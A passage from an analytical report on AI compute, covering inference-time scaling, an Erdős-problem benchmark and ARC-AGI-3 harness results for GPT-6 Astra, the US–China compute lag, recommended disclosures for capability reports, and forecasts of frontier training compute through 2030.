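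A further statistical problem is that newer models have usually had both better methods and more compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this would cut the 22,000-fold estimate by about a factor of ten, which would still leave an average of 2-fold a year. Rates of 2-fold to 10-fold a year therefore have reasonable support, while 60-fold would be a poor basis for planning several years ahead.

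### Compute used after training

A finished model can also do more if its operator gives it more inference compute, for example by letting it reason for longer. The 400-billion-parameter model from the worked case needs 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens and 8 × 10¹⁶ to write 100,000, not counting the operations for attention. Each token depends on the ones before it, so long reasoning takes time. On the server of eight H100s described earlier, 100,000 tokens would take about 25 minutes.

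Another way is to try the same problem repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in three chance of success, three attempts give a 70% chance of at least one success. If the chance is one in a thousand, it takes about 700 attempts to reach 50%. The attempts can run at the same time, so an operator with more chips can finish sooner. But repetition is most useful when someone can easily recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program against its tests.

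An operator can also divide a project among many agents. This works when the parts are separate, such as when each agent searches different documents, but the agents use extra compute to coordinate and check each other's work. If each step depends on the last, adding agents may help very little.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics is a good test of inference compute because a computer can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced a benchmark based on problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of these problems, chose 68 that were unsolved in August and that he considered especially interesting and difficult.

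Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then ran more attempts with Astra, giving it larger budgets and varying the software. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
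| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem. All the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The successful attempts cost about $4,600 of that, and the cheapest successful attempts, one for each of the five solved problems, cost $1,586. A developer that published only its cheapest successful attempts could therefore report a cost more than 100 times too low.

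Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that announcements of AI results in mathematics often leave out the failures, the cost and the amount of human help. thezvi adds in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the price of a result should include part of the model's development cost.

More compute clearly helped on some problems. During the original benchmark run, Astra disproved problem 1, which Erdős traced back to 1931, but at $405 the solution cost too much for the result to count. Extra attempts did not help on most problems. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the others, two to five per problem, and solved none. That is too few to rule out a low chance of success, and Epoch AI did not vary the budget systematically.

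The test may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, because the model has to write its proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its proof took 18 pages of ordinary text. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a known result that the Lean library lacked.

The attempts used a modest amount of hardware. At $2 per H100-hour, the typical price in Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, $220,000 would rent about 1,500 H100s for three days. OpenAI's prices presumably include a margin, so the attempts probably used less computing power than that. Anyone who already had the model could repeat the whole search with a small fraction of the chips needed to train it.

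By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Outsiders can't tell how much of this progress came from better models and how much from larger budgets without knowing how many attempts OpenAI made and what they cost.

### When the software matters more than the budget

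ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. An organisation called ARC Prize tests AI systems on it, and the organisation's human testers could solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model under two software set-ups, called harnesses.

The standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The table shows the score and total cost at four settings for how much the model reasons:

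| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, score | Standard harness, cost ($ thousand) | Provider adapter, score | Provider adapter, cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 26.1 | 98.6% | 17.3 |
| High | 54.8% | 40.7 | 99.9% | 18.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 38.2 | 98.0% | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 49.8 | 96.7% | 23.5 |

Astra did better and cost less with no reasoning under the provider adapter than with maximum reasoning under the standard harness. Under both set-ups, maximum reasoning cost less than none. A likely explanation is that a model that remembers what it has learned wastes less effort working it out again. On games that Astra solved both ways, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. A higher cost can therefore be a sign of a poor set-up.

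The press widely reported Astra's 99.9% beside a score of 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Sol could have scored higher too. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations. The standard harness is fairer for ranking models, but someone assessing what a capable user could do with a model should also look at the higher score.

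### A gap in chips and a gap in models

The same steps help explain how a country with far fewer chips can be only months behind in its best model. Suppose two countries use the same methods, but one always has R times as much compute for its largest training run. If training compute grows by a factor of c each year and efficiency by a factor of g, the other country reaches the leader's current level after

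log(R) / log(c × g) years

The US received about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 and China about 10%, so R is about 7 if both countries use their chips in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in compute for the largest training runs at fivefold a year. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and China's lag is log(7) / log(15) = 0.72 years, or about nine months. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the lag is about seven months.

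This is only an illustration. If training compute grows only as fast as it did for most of the best models after GPT-4, the lag with threefold efficiency growth is about 15 months. The Institute for Progress estimates a 21-fold gap in compute from chips made in 2026 if China could import none. At the faster rate of compute growth, that gap would mean a lag of 13 or 14 months. Secret methods would lengthen the lag.

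Other factors can shorten the lag. A follower can learn from the leader which ideas work, so it may need fewer experiments and can spend a larger share of its compute on the final run. If it spends 22.6% of its R&D compute on final runs, as MiniMax did, and the leader spends 9.6%, as OpenAI did, the nine-month lag falls to about five months. The evidence that followers spend a larger share is weak, since Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Followers can also train on a leading model's answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

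A country's total compute is also a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. A run like Grok 4's could be completed in 100 days with 145,000 H100s, roughly 9% of China's stock at the end of 2025 if China had a tenth of the world's AI compute. A single Chinese developer might struggle to assemble that many chips, but China would not need to match the American total to complete such a run.

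Benchmarks may make the remaining gap look smaller than it is. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks.

Even if two countries had equally good models, the one with more chips could use its model more. In the earlier example of long conversations, eight H100s served 24 users at once, or three per chip. If each country used a quarter of its end-of-2025 chip stock this way, the US could run about 8.5 million agents at once and China about 1.2 million. That affects how many customers companies can serve and how much work agents can do for researchers, businesses or the armed forces.

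The gap in compute also affects who discovers new methods. A developer with seven times the compute can test seven times as many ideas at the same scale, or test them on larger models, where some improvements help most. A developer with less compute can copy the results but has to wait for them. It can also make fewer attempts at problems that a model solves only occasionally. A government could compensate by reserving chips for its most important projects, which would leave fewer for ordinary users.

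### What a capability report should state

A test result is much easier to interpret if the developer or tester also reports:

- the model's training compute, including post-training, and how they estimated it
- any larger model that supplied training data
- the compute used for the whole project, including experiments
- the limits on tokens, time and money for each attempt
- the number of attempts, including failures, and how they chose the problems
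- the software set-up and any human help.

Money alone is a poor measure of inference compute, because the amount spent depends on the seller's prices. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its main index at about 40% of the cost, which could reflect less computation, cheaper hardware or a smaller profit margin. Recorded costs can also be wrong. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the Erdős benchmark, so the software used GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Epoch AI corrected the scores afterwards, but Astra had planned its work around the wrong budget.

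A token limit avoids this problem. For a different set of unsolved problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) specifies a million output tokens per attempt, four attempts per problem and the tools the model can use. Results at several budgets would be even more useful, because they would show whether a model was still improving when it reached the limit.

Developers may regard exact training compute as a trade secret, but a range would often be enough. The estimate of k in *A Rosetta Stone* implies that a threefold difference in training compute corresponds to only about three months of recent progress.

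## Forecasting the compute available to frontier developers

Few developers disclose even a range for their training compute, so outsiders usually estimate a run from the hardware behind it:

compute of a run = chips × peak throughput × utilisation × time × share of the chips assigned to the run

Forecasters use the same formula with the values they expect in future. They know none of these inputs exactly, and the errors multiply.

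### A worked range

Suppose a developer can use 0.8 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates in this range for Anthropic (1.19 million) and Meta's AI lab (996,000) at the end of 2025. By late 2026, single sites such as Colossus 2 and New Carlisle had about this much computing power. Each H100-equivalent can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8 bits. The table gives assumed ranges for the other inputs, and its last column shows each input's share of the total uncertainty, measured on a logarithmic scale.

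| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low | Part of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents (millions) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 19% |
| Utilisation | 30% | 45% | 1.5 | 19% |
| Length of the run (days) | 90 | 150 | 1.7 | 24% |
| Share assigned to the run | 30% | 70% | 2.3 | 39% |

With every input at its lowest value, the run takes

0.8 × 10⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.30 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

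With every input at its highest, it takes 9.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about nine times as much. The four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If they vary independently and each range covers 90% of the possibilities, the combined 90% range is 1.9 to 5.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, only about a threefold difference.

The share adds the most uncertainty and is the hardest input to observe. Knowing it exactly would narrow the ninefold range to less than fourfold, whereas knowing the exact number of chips would narrow the range only to about sixfold.

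OpenAI's past spending suggests that the lower half of the range is more likely. Its final training runs accounted for about 7% of its compute spending in 2024. A run that uses 30% of a fleet for 90 days takes 7% of the fleet's capacity for the year, while one that uses 70% for 150 days takes 29%. OpenAI also divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, so a run using 70% of the fleet would have taken chips away from its customers.

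The calculation also assumes a fixed peak rate, which is uncertain. If the developer trains with 16-bit numbers, the peak rate halves, and so do both ends of the range.

### Why training runs have grown faster than clusters

The table lists the main growth rates. Its sources include Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated in November, and the survey of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues, which ends in March 2025.

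| What grew | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold | Since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Length of frontier training runs | 1.4-fold | Since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| 16-bit performance of leading clusters | 2.5-fold | 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Power of leading clusters | 2.0-fold | 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Hardware cost of leading clusters | 1.9-fold | 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
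| Computing power of the largest single site | 3.3-fold | Since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's computing power | About 4-fold | 2023–2025 | Epoch AI |

Training compute grew 5-fold a year, while the performance of leading clusters grew 2.5-fold. Longer training runs explain a factor of 1.4. Much of the remaining difference comes from the measurements by Pilz and colleagues, whose 2.5-fold figure includes government machines and counts only 16-bit performance. Company-owned clusters, rated at the fastest precision their chips support, grew 3.0-fold a year in performance. Multiplying 3.0 by 1.4 gives 4.2, which matches an earlier estimate of growth in training compute from 2018 to 2024. To sustain 5-fold growth, developers would also have to give each run a larger share of a cluster or combine several clusters.

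Training runs cannot keep getting longer at this rate, because a developer that starts early commits itself to old chips and methods. Suppose a run has a fixed end date and uses the hardware and methods available on its first day. If these improve by a combined factor of r each year, the value of a run lasting t years is proportional to

t / rᵗ

The best length for a training run is 1 / ln(r) years, where r is the combined yearly improvement in methods and hardware per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3-fold a year and hardware per dollar 1.35-fold, so r is 4.05 and the best length is 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. If methods improved 6-fold a year, the best length would be less than six months. Epoch AI expects runs to reach the length limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029.

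The limit is less strict than the formula suggests, because a developer can add new chips during a run. Competition could also make developers stop well before the limit to release a model sooner. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes a maximum of one year instead and puts the turning point around March 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, its estimate of growth in training compute falls from 4.8-fold to 3.2-fold a year.

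Developers could then give each run a larger share of a cluster. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company clusters consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. If clusters grow 3-fold a year and runs grow 5-fold without getting longer, that margin would last

log(10) / log(5/3) ≈ 4.5 years

But the margin may already have shrunk. If Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP took 100 days at 40% utilisation, it needed a peak of about 1.45 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Colossus, with 200,000 chips, had a peak of about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 8 bits, only 2.8 times as much. That margin would last two years.

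By combining sites, the largest developers can again postpone the limit on their growth, until they use most of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their compute starts at 20% of the world's total and grows 4-fold a year while the total grows 3-fold, their share reaches 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

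Growth in the world's total compute may slow too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much AI computing power each year, so a 30% increase in investment, to $1 trillion, could buy roughly twice as much new compute in 2027 as in 2026, compared with recent growth of 2.5-fold. For the world's total to grow 4-fold a year, investment would have to more than double annually.

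### What linking and renting change

Linking sites helps most with electricity. Epoch AI reports that US requests to connect loads of 200 MW or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. A developer using several sites can look for spare capacity in many places. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the existing US grid could supply 76 GW to new data centres if those centres cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW, so they might fit within that capacity even if no single site could supply them. But many other data centres would also need that electricity.

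Linking chips and data centres does not increase the supply of chips. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, so manufacturers cannot respond quickly to an unexpected rise in demand. Pilz and colleagues calculate that a cluster of two million chips in 2030 would take between 1% and 27% of that year's production. The range is wide because the starting level of production is uncertain and they assume it grows anywhere from 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year. Linking also does not relieve the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and each extra site usually needs enough memory for its own copy of the model.

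Financing also limits how much compute developers can obtain. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic raised money for a project it announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than 1 GW of TPU systems and about $15.2 billion to build five data centres. Each site has between 168 and 430 MW, and several data-centre developers are building them at the same time. Epoch AI's account does not show whether Anthropic will link the sites for training.

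Lenders accepted the risk partly because Anthropic's suppliers shared it. Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of the TPU debt, up to a reported maximum loss of $29 billion. The largest part of the debt pays 5.75% interest, while the part without a guarantee, which is also repaid last, pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. That seems right for 2026, but supplier guarantees themselves depend on the boom in AI spending and might become harder to get when developers most need them.

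Better networks affect utilisation, a different input in the formula. Raising utilisation from 30% to 45% adds as much training compute as buying 50% more chips. A developer that cannot get more power or hardware can still make this gain, and a count of its chips would not show it.

Renting can change a developer's capacity even faster. Anthropic gained roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1, equal to a quarter of its own estimated capacity at the end of 2025 and nearly half of SpaceX's, but the world's total did not change. A forecast based on construction can therefore get the total right and still rank the developers in the wrong order.

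### Published forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Some forecasts of AI compute cover the world's stock of chips, while others cover the largest site or the largest training run. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in April 2025 for a scenario about rapid AI progress, covers the world's stock.

| Forecast | Date | Prediction | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | December 2027 | 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide | Chip supply allows growth of 2.25-fold a year |
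| Epoch AI | Late 2027 | 2.5 million H100-equivalents in the largest training run | Training runs keep growing at past rates |
| Epoch AI | January 2028 | 3.7 million H100-equivalents at Meta's Hyperion site | Meta builds on schedule |
| Pilz and colleagues | June 2030 | A leading cluster with 2 million chips, 9 GW and $200 billion of hardware | The trends of 2019–2025 continue |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2030 | Training compute 10,000 times that of GPT-4 | Investment continues |

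The two forecasts for the end of 2027 are compatible, since a run on 2.5 million H100-equivalents would use 2.5% of AI 2027's world total. With 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and 120 days of training, the run would reach about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Extending the 5-fold trend from Grok 4's release in July 2025 gives the same result, as expected, because Epoch AI based its forecast on that trend.

Small differences in annual growth compound into large differences by 2030. The safety report's 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4, a 2023 model, implies growth of slightly less than 4-fold a year. Seven years of 5-fold growth would give a 78,000-fold increase, close to the 100,000-fold increase that the report considers possible with expected chip production. That production could therefore easily support 4-fold annual growth, but 5-fold growth would use most of it.

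The growth rate also determines whether one site would be enough for the largest training run. The cluster that Pilz and colleagues project for June 2030 could perform about 3.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 8.6 months, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. If training compute grows 4-fold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach about 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by then, which one such site could almost supply. Growth of 5-fold a year would bring it to about 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP and require nearly four such sites. Pilz and colleagues expect power constraints to push developers towards several sites, which would make a company's total compute a better measure than its largest cluster.

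Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* extends to 2031 and estimates each region's share of the world's compute. It draws heavily on AI 2027, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

Forecasts of China's computing power depend on policy as well as chip production. Pilz and colleagues expected the US to keep its lead in AI supercomputers for at least six more years, because it controls important steps in the chip supply chain and limits exports. The US has since loosened its limits on some chip sales to China and tightened its limits on chip rentals.

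Huawei's planned 256,000-chip cluster would equal about 130,000 H100s at 8 bits if built from Ascend 950s. A training run using the whole cluster, with the utilisation and length from the worked range, would take 6 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is 14 to 35 times less than Epoch AI's trend for late 2027. Ascend 960s would halve the gap, and China could reduce it further by linking clusters or importing chips. The main doubt is whether Huawei can make enough chips for several developers at once.

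### How earlier forecasts have done

AI 2027's forecast of the world's stock of AI computing power has been fairly accurate so far. It started from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025, which gives 18 million by the end of that year at its growth rate of 2.25-fold a year. Epoch AI later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then and that about 16 million were running, assuming installation took three months. The forecast's starting figure was probably a little too high and its growth rate too low, so the errors partly cancelled out. If the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year continues, there will be about 108 million H100-equivalents in operation by December 2027, and manufacturers will have sold about 135 million.

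Pilz and colleagues' forecast for the leading cluster was too low. They extrapolated that it would have 500,000 H100-equivalents and need 600 MW in June 2026. At their growth rates, it would reach about 730,000 H100-equivalents and 800 MW by November. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists 1,037 MW for New Carlisle and 946 MW for Colossus 2. These figures exclude power for cooling, which Pilz and colleagues included. Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 50% more than the forecast for November.

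A forecast can be hard to score even after the site is complete. When Epoch AI introduced its data-centre database, it forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. That was 26% too high against the figure of 1.1 million, but 7% too low against the 1.5 million that Epoch AI's trends page gave in November.

Forecasts of the compute used by individual models have been less accurate. Each of OpenAI's earlier GPT models used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern, but GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's total compute kept growing about 4-fold a year, so a forecaster could have predicted its capacity accurately and still badly overestimated the compute used for GPT-5.

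### The missing figures for 2026

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an estimate of training compute for that year's closed frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, and acknowledges that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The 5-fold trend is therefore well supported up to about early 2025 and mostly an extrapolation since.

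If the trend has continued, the largest runs passed 10²⁷ FLOP around December 2025 and reached about 5 × 10²⁷ a year later, near the middle of the worked range. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), forecasters predict whether anyone will pass 10²⁷ before June 2027, though a developer may already have done so without disclosing it.

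Other predictions have the same problem. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but outsiders cannot check this even though GPT-6 Astra is now on sale. Epoch AI also projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, by the start of 2027. A count of published estimates could fall well short of 30 simply because developers have become more secretive.

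Financial records give a rough estimate of the compute a developer puts into final training runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If two thirds of that went to research and training, and final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of the research and training share, the figures for OpenAI and MiniMax in the earlier comparison, Anthropic could have put 0.9 to 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP into final runs during the quarter. This assumes $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation at 8 bits. A run that continued into the next quarter could be larger, and the estimate would be too low if Anthropic paid less per H100-equivalent for its newer chips.
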